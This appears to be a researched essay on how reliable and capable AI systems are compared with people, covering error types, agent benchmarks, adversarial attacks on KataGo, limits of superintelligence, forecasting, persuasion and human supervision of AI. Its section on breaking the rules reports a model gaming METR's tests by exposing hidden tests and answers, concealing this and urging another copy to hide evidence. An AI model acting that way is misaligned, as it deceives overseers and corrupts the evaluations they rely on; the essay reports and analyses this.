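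A model can make fewer mistakes even as random error makes up a larger share of them. If its total error falls from 40 units (30 systematic, 10 random) to 10 (4 systematic, 6 random), the random share rises from 25% to 60%, although both kinds of error have shrunk.

Random errors are also easier to reduce. When the researchers averaged several answers from OpenAI's o4-mini, the random part of its error fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, so 32 answers left about a 32nd of it. The systematic part stayed the same, so a vote among copies that share a mistake won't correct it. Averaging also suits exam questions better than action in the world, since an agent that has sent a payment to the wrong account can't go back and try again.

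This evidence is too limited to conclude that very able machines will make mostly random errors. The tasks had clear right answers, and the researchers believed that training had not rewarded the models for the wrong thing in any important way. They worry that if a company does reward the wrong thing, systematic errors will dominate as models become more able.

### Have AI agents become more reliable?

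Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton ran two tests on 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The group includes Kapoor and Narayanan, who made the "normal technology" argument. The models came out between early 2024 and 2026, and the newest include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. One test, GAIA, has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding and combining information from the web. In the other, τ-bench, agents handle requests from simulated airline customers.

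The researchers ran every task five times, reworded the instructions, deliberately made tools fail and asked the agents how confident they were. They concluded that two years of rapid gains in ability had brought only small gains in reliability. Reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and barely on GAIA.

Some aspects improved much more than others. Recent models broke fewer of the airline's rules, and their stated confidence was closer to their average success rate. On GAIA, though, they were not noticeably better at identifying which of their answers were wrong, which is what someone checking their work would most want to know. Most performed well when a tool failed, but many still did worse if a customer wrote "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they can approach a task in more ways.

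The finding depends a good deal on what one means by reliability. The group's score for consistency on a task is

(2*p* − 1)<sup>2</sup>

where *p* is the share of attempts that succeed. An agent that always succeeds scores 1, and so does one that always fails. If an agent's success rate on a task rises from 30% to 70%, its score stays at 0.16 even though it now fails less than half as often. The researchers designed their measures this way on purpose, to separate reliability from ability. A hospital or a bank would care about both, so it might reasonably see more progress in the same results than the Princeton group does.

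The researchers also used only two tests, and gave each model a single set of tools and instructions for each. Earlier researchers had found human errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in one test, such as wrong answers in the marking key, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. On the full set, the agents looked more overconfident than they were, because confident, correct answers were marked wrong when the key was wrong.

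### Beating a superhuman Go program

A machine that is superhuman on average can still lose badly to an opponent that exploits its weaknesses. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. Amateurs could beat their program, yet it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

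The attacking program got KataGo to form a ring of stones around one of the attacker's groups, then surrounded the ring. KataGo seemed not to detect the threat until it was too late to save the ring. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player and one of the researchers, learned the technique and used it without a computer's help to win 14 of 15 games against a program based on KataGo.

A good human player might fall for this once, but would probably recognize it after a few games. KataGo does not learn between games unless its developers retrain it. Such lapses in an otherwise brilliant program are typical of what Chilson and Schwitzgebel call strange intelligence.

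*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences against the attack: a version of KataGo that had practised on positions from the attack, another version trained against a series of new attackers, and a program with a different kind of neural network. Some of the defences stopped the original attack, but all three were vulnerable to attackers newly trained to beat them. Most of the new attacks were variations on the same ring.

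This weakness had little effect on KataGo's ordinary games, because hardly anyone would have found the trick by accident. Such weaknesses matter more in machines that guard money or secrets, because criminals have a reason to look for them and can try millions of times. Go was also a favourable case for the defenders, because its rules are simple and KataGo was much stronger than its human opponents. A machine that is much better than people at a task can therefore still be vulnerable to people who want it to fail.

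### How often people get it wrong

Human experts are inconsistent, so it would be unfair to compare machines with a perfect expert. *Noise* (Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues, 2016), an article in the Harvard Business Review, describes software developers who estimated on two separate days how long the same task would take. Their estimates differed by 71% on average. When pathologists rated the severity of the same biopsy results twice, the correlation between their ratings was only 0.61, where 1 would mean perfect agreement.

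Experts also disagree with each other more than their employers realise. In their book *Noise*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021) describe asking underwriters at an insurance company to price the same customers. Two underwriters typically differed by 55%, while most executives had expected around 10%.

Consistency alone can make a simple machine better than the person it copies. In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) studied 29 clinicians who used the results of a personality test to judge whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He fitted a simple formula to each clinician's judgements. The formulas were generally more accurate than the clinicians they were modelled on, because a formula always treats the same results the same way. Language models do not automatically have this advantage, since they may answer the same question differently each time.

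Driving provides some of the best evidence that a machine can be more reliable than people in the real world. Kusano and colleagues (2025), who work for the robotaxi company Waymo, studied 56.7 million miles that its cars drove without anybody at the wheel. Their paper, in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*, compared the cars' crashes with an estimate for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries, and 96% fewer injury-causing crashes between vehicles at junctions.

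Waymo has an interest in these results, though peer review and the public record of crashes make them more credible than an ordinary company claim. People's crash rate is hard to estimate because they don't report every minor accident. The cars drove in only a few American cities, mostly on ordinary streets. The distance was also too short to compare deaths, since American drivers have roughly one fatal crash every 80 million miles.

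Even with these limits, the evidence shows that self-driving cars can have fewer serious accidents than people, as Rapaport asked, at least for one company in places it knows well. Waymo's cars can see in all directions at once and are never impaired by alcohol, tiredness or phones, and their makers spent many years on this single task. But the cars are not more intelligent than human drivers in any general sense. Their record therefore shows little about how reliable a general machine would be at work nobody had specially prepared it for.

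### Breaking the rules

A machine can also get the right result in a way that its users have forbidden. This differs from an error because the machine may have carried out its plan exactly. The difference mattered in June, when METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a fault in the test or uses a method that the task rules out. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its early submissions that revealed the tests its final program would have to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Researchers detected cheating more often than in any other public model they had tested with the same setup, and the estimate of its time horizon depended almost entirely on how they treated it:

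| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | more than 270 hours | not given |

METR does not consider any of the three estimates a robust measure of the model's ability. The lowest may be too low, because a model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly. The highest includes successes that show skill at finding faults in tests, which is a real ability but not the one the researchers wanted to measure. The third leaves out the cheating attempts, which removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

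It isn't always clear whether a model breaks a rule deliberately. The wording of the instructions can affect how often it cheats, and some models may not recognise that a shortcut is not allowed. But METR also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol concealed misbehaviour and, in incidents OpenAI shared with METR, tried to instruct another copy to hide the evidence, which a simple misunderstanding would not explain.

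A more capable machine should avoid many ordinary errors, but it may also be better at finding shortcuts and hiding them. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some tasks, and a buyer who looked only at how many it appeared to complete would have counted the cheating as a sign of reliability.

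## How much could intelligence beyond the human level achieve?

A machine could be far more intelligent than people and still do a task only slightly better, if people already do it almost as well as possible. Headroom is the distance between the best human performance on a task and the best performance possible. Tic-tac-toe has no headroom, while chess has a lot, since the world champion could hope for only an occasional draw against the best programs. For most work, such as treating cancer or running a government, people don't know how much headroom there is because they have never seen the best possible performance.

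### Are people universal explainers?

David Deutsch, the physicist who founded the field of quantum computing, thinks no machine could understand anything that people can't. In a podcast interview with Patel, *David Deutsch*, he argued, like Hassabis, that a brain can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory. Machines can therefore have better hardware than ours only by being faster or having more memory, and people can add both. If somebody builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking.

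The astronomer Martin Rees suspects that some concepts are beyond us, as quantum mechanics is beyond apes. Deutsch replied that if understanding such a concept required a special piece of brain, that piece would be a kind of computer exchanging signals with the rest of the brain, and an artificial device that sent the same signals could replace it. He calls people "universal explainers" because he thinks we can explain anything that can be explained. In his view, a human-level AI would also be a universal explainer, and there is no higher kind of explainer it could become.

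Even if Deutsch is right, differences in speed can be decisive. Suppose a chess program examines a million positions a second and spends a minute on each of 40 moves. A person could do the same calculations by hand and play just as well, but at ten seconds a position, working nonstop, the game would take more than 700 years.

Patel doubted that people could expand their speed and memory so easily. He mentioned a survey in which more than a fifth of American adults could not do tasks such as finding the expiry date on a driving licence, and asked whether those adults could explain quantum computing. Deutsch said that, except in people with brain damage, the obstacle was what they had learned and wanted to learn. Some of his relatives who were forced to emigrate had quickly learned languages they never expected to speak. Patel answered that identical twins raised apart have very similar IQ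 scores, which suggests that people differ in hardware. Deutsch thought some uncontrolled factor might explain this, but he could not say what.

Commenters in the online discussion *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* raised two further objections. The first is that a truly universal computer needs unlimited memory, which no brain has, so some theories may be too big for a human brain to hold. The second is that carrying out a calculation is different from understanding it. For example, a small child could learn to manipulate the symbols of Boolean logic without knowing what they were for.

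Deutsch likes to quote Einstein's remark that he and his pencil were cleverer than he was. One commenter answered that the understanding must then belong to Einstein and the pencil together. This hardly matters with a pencil, because Einstein did nearly all the thinking. It matters more with a machine that does a century's worth of reasoning and gives its owner a one-page summary. Deutsch's argument is a reason to doubt that superintelligence would be permanently incomprehensible, but a poor reason to expect that people could keep up with it.

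### Limits on any intelligence

Genewein and colleagues list six kinds of limit on any superintelligence. The first is basic physics. Nothing travels faster than light, a finite space can hold only so much information, and erasing information takes energy, at least about 3 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules per bit at room temperature. A machine that used 20 watts, like the brain, could therefore erase up to 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> bits a second. That is thousands of times the 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second in Lawrence's estimate for simulating a brain, although a single operation may erase many bits. The energy limit therefore leaves plenty of room for machines to compute more than the brain does.

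The speed of light could be more limiting. A signal needs about 67 milliseconds to reach the other side of the Earth, and an ordinary processor runs about 130 million cycles in that time. A mind spread across the planet would therefore be slow to send information between its distant parts, compared with how fast each part could compute.

Two of the other limits concern acting in the world. As in AI research, a machine would have to wait for the results of any experiment it could not simulate. It would also need time, energy and materials to build things, and some arrangements of matter may be impossible to produce. A superintelligence that knew how to restore the pre-industrial climate would still have to deal with about a trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide.

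Computational complexity limits what even a very fast machine can calculate. Suppose a delivery company wants the shortest round trip through a set of cities. With 10 cities there are 181,440 routes, and with 20 there are about 6 × 10<sup>16</sup>. A computer that checked a trillion routes a second would need 17 hours for 20 cities, but 140 billion years for 30. A machine a million times faster would still need 140,000 years for 30 cities.

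But the company doesn't have to check every route, because mathematicians have found much better methods and a route that is nearly the shortest is usually good enough. Genewein and colleagues point out that many complexity limits apply only to the worst cases, and that approximate solutions often work well in practice. A more intelligent machine might find better methods than ours, which would help it far more than extra speed.

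Some kinds of problem have no general method of solution. No program can determine, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. For example, a program could search for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and stop if it found one. Nobody knows whether that program would ever stop. A superintelligence might prove the answer in this case, but neither it nor we could have a method that works for every program.

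Genewein and colleagues admit that these limits are little help in predicting specific achievements. We can't tell from any of them whether a superintelligence could cure ageing or simulate an entire human brain.

### How noise limits prediction

The remaining limit is incomplete observation, as in weather forecasting. Sotala explains that forecasters have far fewer measurements than they would need to describe the whole atmosphere, and that small errors in those measurements grow over the forecast period. If the errors doubled every two days, measuring the starting conditions twice as precisely would let forecasters predict two days further ahead with the same accuracy. Predicting 20 days further ahead would require measurements about a thousand times as precise.

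Sotala reports that critics such as Lawrence have used this kind of unpredictability to argue that, past some point, extra intelligence has limited benefit. A planner who looks further ahead has to consider a rapidly growing number of possible futures and is less sure about each. The same problem would affect a machine trying to predict how a society would react to a new law.

But Sotala replies that a limit can exist without people being near it. The speed of light limits how fast anyone can travel, for example, and walking is far slower than that. He says the accuracy of a long-range prediction depends on the data, the model and the time available for computing. A more intelligent machine could build a better model and use its computing time more efficiently. It could also work out which new measurements would help most, although somebody would still have to make them.

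### The best possible agent

There is a mathematical description of the most intelligent agent possible, at least by the Legg-Hutter measure. Hutter devised it and named it AIXI. It starts with no knowledge of the world it is in and considers every world that a computer program could describe. It gives each one a weight proportional to

2<sup>−*K*</sup> × *P*

where *K* is the world's complexity in bits, as in the Legg-Hutter formula, and *P* is the probability that this world would have produced everything AIXI has observed so far. Worlds that predict the observations badly therefore lose weight.

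For example, suppose that AIXI sees a light that can be on or off each second. On one hypothesis, which takes 10 bits to describe, the light alternates, starting with on. On another, which takes 8 bits, the light is random. At first the random hypothesis has four times the weight of the other. Each second that the light fits the alternating pattern halves the random hypothesis's weight, since a random light had only a 50% chance of fitting it. After two seconds the two hypotheses are equally likely, and after ten the alternating one is 256 times as likely as the random one.

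AIXI then chooses the action with the highest expected total reward, averaged over all the worlds according to their weights. It needs no separate instruction to explore, because the expected reward of pressing an unfamiliar button already includes the value of what AIXI might learn from it. Someone must specify how much AIXI should value a reward now compared with one next year, because no single answer is right for tasks that never end.

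No other agent gets a higher average reward than AIXI under these weights. But a specialised program can beat AIXI in a particular world. For example, a chess program could beat it at chess before AIXI had learned the rules. AIXI would also make mistakes, because it starts with no knowledge and could never learn to predict the toss of a fair coin.

Nobody can build AIXI, because calculating the weights requires knowing what every possible program would do. Some programs run for ever without producing anything, and there is no general method for identifying them. Engineers could build an approximation that considers only short programs and gives each a limited time, but every extra bit of length doubles the number of programs. There are about 2.5 × 10<sup>30</sup> programs of up to 100 bits, and testing them all at a billion billion a second would take around 80,000 years. A description of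 anything as complicated as a kitchen would be much longer than 100 bits.

AIXI also cannot represent itself as part of the world, because it considers only worlds that a computer could simulate, and no computer can simulate AIXI. It could not, for example, represent the possibility that somebody might take its hardware apart. Genewein and colleagues say that a recent extension of the theory deals with this problem.

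They compare the theory to thermodynamics, which sets limits on the efficiency of engines but doesn't explain how to build a good one. They also suggest that training a large model to predict text is a very rough approximation of AIXI's prediction method. In their view, this gives some support to the idea that present methods could lead to superintelligence, but the argument is neither complete nor conclusive. AIXI defines the top of one scale, but it doesn't show how far below that people are or how close a practical machine might get.

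### Power from tools and institutions

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that it is a mistake to focus on intelligence rather than power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. We are biologically almost the same as our distant ancestors, yet we can alter the planet's climate because we have better knowledge and tools. In their view, we are in a sense already superintelligent compared with people who lived before technology.

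They consider AI another of these tools. They accept that its capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they see no useful sense in which it is more intelligent than people who use it.

They also expect few real-world cognitive tasks to leave as much room for outperforming people as chess does. Machines dominate chess because people calculate slowly, and most work does not depend on rapid calculation. Where it does, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build narrow automatic systems for the fast parts and people keep control of the whole. Narayanan distinguishes three limits on human ability in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for a talk. People are limited by computation in chess, by the nature of the task in writing, and by missing knowledge in medical research. A faster mind would have an obvious advantage only where computation is the limit, although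 a better scientist could presumably also acquire the missing knowledge sooner.

In a 2026 reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens objects that comparing AI with AI-assisted people guarantees the result, since any improvement in AI also counts as an improvement in the people who use it. After losing to Deep Blue, Kasparov promoted a form of chess in which people and computers played as teams, and claimed for years that such teams were stronger than any computer alone. By about 2013, according to the blogger, the human partner had become useless. The team was at least as good as the computer only if the human let the computer choose the moves.

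The blogger also asks how people got their technology, if not by being intelligent. This is a fair point, although it doesn't contradict everything Narayanan and Kapoor say. Our brains have changed very little while our power has grown enormously, so intelligence alone can't explain the growth. But chimpanzees have had just as long to accumulate technology and still have only simple tools. Some level of intelligence seems to be necessary for tools to accumulate, and if a machine invented tools faster than we do, the power they provide would grow faster too.

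The blogger's other examples are protein folding and theorem proving. Predictions of protein shapes had stalled at around 40% accuracy before AlphaFold reached about 90%. That left a lot of room to improve on human performance, and the blogger thinks slow human thinking was not the problem. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that AlphaFold is a tool that biologists use, and that their prediction allowed for a few such tasks. But which tasks have this much room for improvement may matter more than how many do. If AI research is one of them, it could matter more than a thousand office jobs in which people already perform near the limit.

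Another reply, *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, is about the name. It interprets Narayanan as expecting gradual progress over the next few decades towards systems that could replace people in much of what they do. If he does, the disagreement is mainly about speed, and "normal" is an odd word for the result.

### Intelligence as a collective achievement

In a related argument, the linguist Celeste Rodriguez Louro and the biologist Jennifer Rodger object to comparing AI with individual people, because they argue that human intelligence is mostly collective (*Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point*, The Conversation, 2026). Scientists rely on methods, institutions and a language that other people developed over many generations, and groups with diverse members who communicate well can outperform their best member. By this argument, a machine could write a better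 essay than any student without surpassing the civilisation that invented writing.

This objection works well against Good's definition of superintelligence, but less well against the one Genewein and colleagues use, which already compares the machine with large groups of experts.

Rodriguez Louro and Rodger also say that AI systems process information in isolation and do not cooperate. That was already doubtful when they wrote it, and it is hard to defend now that agents have exchanged messages while working on the Navier–Stokes problem. The agents divided up the problem and built on each other's work, which is the part of cooperation that matters most for solving it, even if exchanging messages is far from sharing a culture.

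Their point about diversity is stronger. They say that about 80% of online content is in ten of the world's more than 7,000 languages. A million copies of a model trained on that content might vary less in outlook than a few hundred people from different countries. They add that people learn through touch, movement and emotion, which language models lack. This could leave gaps in machines' practical or social knowledge, but it would not stop them from surpassing us at work that requires neither.

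AI may also be part of human collective intelligence already. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), Farrell and Shalizi compare large models to markets, bureaucracies, libraries and languages, all of which help people use what others know. They think it is a mistake to see such models as early forms of independent agents. If they are right, asking whether AI will surpass humanity is a little like asking whether libraries will. The comparison fits a chatbot that summarises research better than an agent that does the research.

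### Forecasting world events

Narayanan and Kapoor made two testable predictions. The first is that AI will not be able to "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people work in teams and have simple automated tools. They think even the best possible forecasts of these events would have a high error, and that trained people are already close to that limit.

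A common way to score forecasts shows what this means. If a forecaster gives an event a probability *p*, the penalty is (1 − *p*)<sup>2</sup> if it happens and *p*<sup>2</sup> if it doesn't. Suppose that an election is so uncertain that the favourite really has a 60% chance. The best possible forecast is 60%, and its average penalty is

0.6 × 0.4<sup>2</sup> + 0.4 × 0.6<sup>2</sup> = 0.24

A less skilled forecaster who says 70% has an average penalty of 0.25. Perfect judgement would therefore improve the score by only 4%.

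But whether the favourite "really has a 60% chance" depends on what the forecaster knows. If a machine could find evidence that raised the favourite's chance to 90% in half of such elections and lowered it to 30% in the other half, its average penalty would fall to 0.15. Part of the error that seemed irreducible would then have come from human ignorance. The blogger mainly objects on the same grounds, that people can't tell how random the world is from their own failures to predict it.

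The blogger says that events are already proving Narayanan and Kapoor wrong, and cites figures from the Forecasting Research Institute. These put language models ahead of the median member of the public but about 20% behind "superforecasters", people with exceptional forecasting records. On the institute's trend line, models would match superforecasters by the middle of 2027. The figures suggest that the prediction could soon prove wrong, but they do not refute it, because the median member of the public is not a trained forecaster and matching superforecasters would not be outperforming them.

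An AI system has also won a Metaculus Cup, a tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus in which people and programs predict the same events. This is more impressive than beating the median member of the public, because some of the contestants are very good forecasters. However, the tournament ranks contestants individually and not all of its questions are about geopolitics, so it does not test whether AI can beat a trained team at predicting elections.

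Luck also affects who comes first. Suppose the two forecasters above each predicted 50 elections of that kind. The worse forecaster, who always said 70%, would still get the better score about 24% of the time. With many contestants, the winner is likely to have been lucky as well as skilled. Repeated wins against teams of superforecasters would be much stronger evidence that Narayanan and Kapoor were wrong.

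### Persuading people against their own interests

The second prediction is that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own self-interest. Narayanan and Kapoor stress self-interest because participants in many persuasion tests lose nothing by being persuaded. In one AI evaluation they discuss, some participants only had to say whether they believed a claim. Others could donate a £20 bonus to charity, but people often give to charity voluntarily.

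The blogger cites a controlled study from 2025 in which GPT-4, given personal information about its opponents, was usually more persuasive than people in one-to-one debates. People lose nothing by changing their minds in a debate, so the study does not test the prediction either. The blogger also mentions suicides linked to conversations with chatbots. Those cases are much closer to the harm Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind, but they do not show what caused the deaths or how chatbots compare with trained human persuaders.

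The most relevant evidence comes from *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026), a preprint by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute and Oxford. They found that AI was more persuasive than both debate champions and professional canvassers. It was nearly three times as effective as the canvassers at raising real-money donations.

The study meets two of the conditions, since the human persuaders were experts and the donors gave up something of value. It does not clearly meet the third, because a donor who gives to a cause she cares about may be satisfied despite having less money. Narayanan and Kapoor had also already said that donations show little about whether AI could persuade people to do something dangerous. The study therefore does not refute their exact prediction, but their broader claim, that trained people are close to the limit of what persuasion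 can achieve, looks much weaker. Professional canvassers practise constantly and find out at once whether they have succeeded, so one would expect them to be near that limit if anyone is.

Narayanan and Kapoor qualify their view by saying it is unclear how much allowance to make for minor human limitations, such as limited patience in persuasion or poor calibration in forecasting (events that someone calls 70% likely should happen about 70% of the time). If a machine persuaded more people only because it never got tired or irritable, they could say that it had no deeper understanding of human motives, but that distinction would matter little to the people it persuaded.

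Researchers can't ethically test whether a machine could talk people into seriously harming themselves, but they could test something milder. They might give participants £50 and have a persuader try to talk them into handing it over, when doing so wouldn't help a charity or anyone they cared about. If AI got the money far more often than professional salespeople did, the prediction would be hard to defend.

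## How would people work with a machine that is abler but still errs?

People who work with a machine that is better at the job than they are will sometimes disagree with it, and the machine will usually, but not always, be right. How they should respond depends partly on how often the machine is wrong, but more on whether they can tell when it is.

### Adviser, colleague, tool or stranger

People who expect machines to be both abler and more reliable than we are will probably defer to them, much as most of us defer to a calculator. Deferring can make sense even if the machine makes mistakes, as long as overruling it would cause more. The risk is that nobody notices when the machine is wrong.

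Turing's guessing machine, which errs for the same reasons a mathematician does, is more like a fallible colleague. People argue with a colleague, ask for reasons and look at the evidence, and either side may change its mind. This works less well if the machine is very persuasive, because a system that can out-argue debate champions may sometimes convince people when it is wrong.

Narayanan and Kapoor regard AI as a tool to supervise. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they expect people and organisations to stay in control, and "AI control" to take up a growing share of people's work. Narayanan predicts in his slides that most tasks will eventually consist of specifying what AI should do and controlling it. He compares this to the industrial revolution, which also redefined work almost completely. Supervisors don't have to be better than the machine at its job, but they need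 some way to tell when it has gone wrong.

If AI is a strange intelligence, it is harder to know which errors to watch for. Chilson and Schwitzgebel warn against judging a system's overall ability from one bizarre failure or one impressive success. A program that mistakes a strawberry for a toy poodle may still be excellent with other pictures, just as people can fall for optical illusions without being stupid. We may learn very little about the rest of a machine's work from a childish mistake, even though most of us would stop taking tax advice from an accountant who couldn't add. Users would have to learn how reliable the machine is at each kind of task separately.

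Unfamiliar errors can be an advantage if they are obvious to people. A machine that failed only on cases any child could get right would be easy to correct. But a strange answer may also be a brilliant one. AlphaGo's 37th move against Lee Sedol surprised experts, and a human supervisor who could veto moves might well have blocked it.

### How a reviewer can make things worse

Suppose a machine answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 950 right. A human reviewer then checks every answer, catching 60% of the machine's errors (30 of 50) but wrongly overturning 5% of its correct answers (47 or 48 of 950). The pair gets about 932 right, so the machine would have done better alone.

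The reviewer seems quite good, with a 60% chance of catching any given error and only a 5% chance of spoiling any given correct answer. But the machine gives 19 correct answers for every wrong one, so there are far more opportunities to spoil an answer than to rescue one. If *e* is the machine's error rate, *c* the share of errors the reviewer catches and *w* the share of correct answers the reviewer overturns, the pair beats the machine only if

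*w* < *c* × *e* / (1 − *e*)

In this case the limit is 0.6 × 0.05 / 0.95, or about 3.2%. It gets stricter as the machine improves:

| Machine alone, right answers per 1,000 | With this reviewer, on average | Highest rate of wrong overrides at which the reviewer helps |
|---|---|---|
| 800 | 880 | 15% |
| 950 | 932.5 | 3.2% |
| 990 | 946.5 | 0.6% |
| 999 | 949.7 | 0.06% |

The reviewer greatly improves the weakest machine's results but worsens those of the other three. Even a perfect machine would end up with only 950 right answers, because the reviewer would overturn 5% of its 1,000 correct ones.

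The reviewer's doubts can still be useful. In the original example, the reviewer objects to 77 or 78 answers, and 39% of those objections are correct. If nobody can investigate further, it is better to accept the machine's answer every time. But if a laboratory test can settle the disputed cases, the pair will get 980 right, because the test confirms the 30 correct objections and rejects the others. A hospital could therefore require doctors who disagree with the machine to order a test instead of overruling it.

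Counting right answers also treats all mistakes as equally bad. If the machine's 50 errors were all missed cancers, and the reviewer's mistakes only sent healthy people for another scan, many patients would accept 48 unnecessary scans to find 30 more cancers. The hospital should first check whether it could get the same result more cheaply by setting the machine to flag possible cancers more often.

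An employer can test a reviewer by slipping in cases with known answers, some of which the machine got wrong. The test measures how often the reviewer catches the machine's errors and how often the reviewer overrules its correct answers. Without it, the employer may remember the errors the reviewer caught and never hear about the correct answers the reviewer overruled.

### Experiments with human–AI teams

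*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone and how well they did together. The researchers extracted 370 effect sizes, which express a difference in performance as a fraction of the usual spread in scores, so that different tasks can be compared.

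On average, people working with AI did better than people working alone, with an effect of 0.64. But they did worse than whichever of the two, people or AI, did better alone, with an effect of −0.23 (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

People and AI together beat either alone by 0.46 when the people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better.

One set of experiments in the analysis shows this difference. The same kind of participants used the same interface on several tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time. Alone, people correctly identified fake hotel reviews 55% of the time, barely better than chance. With the AI's help they reached 69%. They would have reached 73% by always agreeing with it, so in every hundred reviews they must have wrongly overruled it four more times than they rightly did. On classifying pictures of birds,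 people got 81% right alone and 90% with the AI. That is 17 points better than the AI alone, so they must have corrected at least 17 of its 27 errors in every hundred pictures.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine. If so, people would find it harder to supervise a machine much abler than themselves. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference on average, although researchers had given both a lot of attention.

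Some people accept a machine's suggestions without checking them, which researchers call over-reliance, and others ignore good suggestions because they distrust machines. Rare errors probably encourage over-reliance. If a machine is wrong once in 1,000 answers, somebody who carefully checks 100 of them has a 90% chance of finding no errors, and may reasonably wonder whether checking is worth the effort. Telling such people to be more sceptical could lead them to override more correct answers, and at that error rate even a few wrong overrides would outweigh the benefit of the errors caught.

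The results vary a lot around these averages, and the experiments predate the AI agents of 2026. About 85% of the effect sizes came from tasks in which people chose from a fixed set of options. In tasks such as writing a text or making an image, people and AI together did slightly better than the stronger partner alone, with an effect size of 0.19, but this average rests on only 34 results and could have been due to chance. The analysis also left out tasks that neither people nor AI could do alone, where teamwork might matter most. Comparing the combination with the better partner also assumes that somebody knows in advance which partner is better.

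In more than 95% of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments divided the task between the person and the AI in advance. Their average effect was 0.22, but the confidence interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87, so it is too early to say whether dividing the work is better.

### The rise and decline of chess teams

Chess players have worked with machines better than themselves for longer than almost anyone else. Kasparov played the first public match between human–computer teams in León, Spain, in 1998, and drew 3–3 with Veselin Topalov. In the freestyle tournaments that began in 2005, anyone could enter with any combination of people and programs. A team of amateurs skilled at using chess software won the first big one, surprising people who had expected the grandmasters to win.

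It is less certain that these teams were better than programs playing alone. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* uses a later program, Stockfish 4, to judge 850 performances by freestyle teams and 849 by programs from 2005 to 2008. Teams gave 85 of the 100 performances that agreed most often with Stockfish's choice of move. But in a ranking by average size of error, the teams did slightly worse than the programs. The teams may have found the best move more often but made slightly worse mistakes when they missed it. Some of the programs also had more time to choose their moves than the teams did, which makes the comparison less fair.

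When people and chess programs played as a team, the person usually decided which program to trust when several disagreed, according to Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024). Then the programs became so strong that choosing between them was pointless. The choice mattered again when programs that worked on quite different principles appeared, but now another program makes it. So managing machines is no more certain to remain a human job than the work itself.

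In a large freestyle tournament in 2017, a program playing alone came first and the best human–computer team came third. People remained useful for longer in correspondence chess, in which players have days to choose a move and may use any program. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Edwards (2023) describes how he used to win by doing more research than his opponents. In a 2017 game, he beat the Russian champion with a move he had prepared before play started. Both people and programs had overlooked it because it seemed at first to lose a piece.

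Edwards won the world correspondence championship a few years later, but with only two more wins than losses, and one of his wins came from a clerical error. An earlier champion had finished with twelve more. In another game from the championship Edwards won, he spent 37 moves manoeuvring to make his opponent advance a single pawn. He thought he could force it forward again, but this would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, which allows a player to claim a draw, and the game was drawn.

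Strong correspondence chess tournaments now regularly end without a single win. If people were still finding many moves that the programs missed, some of them should be winning. The draws don't prove that the human players contribute nothing, though, since two perfect teams would probably draw every game too.

### When checking is easier than doing

A person can supervise a much abler machine if the machine's work is easy to check. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes a while, but anyone told that they are 83 and 97 can confirm it in a minute.

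Suppose that a job takes a person *D* hours, that a machine does it correctly with probability *p*, and that checking its work takes *C* hours and always gives the right verdict. If the work fails the check, the person does the job from scratch. The person then spends *C* + (1 − *p*)*D* hours on average, so using the machine saves time only if

*C* < *p* × *D*

Suppose a job takes a person eight hours and a machine gets it right half the time. If the person checks the machine's work and redoes the job when it is wrong, using the machine saves time on average only if checking takes less than four hours. If checking takes half an hour, the person's average time falls from eight hours to four and a half. If it takes six hours, the average rises to ten.

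Formal proofs are close to the ideal case. To know whether a theorem with a Lean proof is true, a mathematician only has to read the formal statement and its definitions, which can be far shorter than the proof. Understanding why the theorem is true may take much longer, as the mathematicians who studied OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof found.

Computer programs are also fairly easy to check, because people can run them. But tests cover only the situations somebody thought of. A program that passes a thousand tests may still fail on a customer whose surname contains an apostrophe, or be too badly organised to change later. An AI rewarded for passing the tests may also look for ways to pass them without doing the job, as GPT-5.6 Sol did.

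Many important judgements cannot be tested quickly. If a machine advises a company to close a factory, the results may take years to appear, and nobody will ever see what would have happened if the factory had stayed open. The directors can check the figures in the machine's report and ask another system to look for mistakes. But to check the conclusion, they have to think the question through themselves, and if the machine is better at this than they are, their answer is less likely to be right than the machine's.

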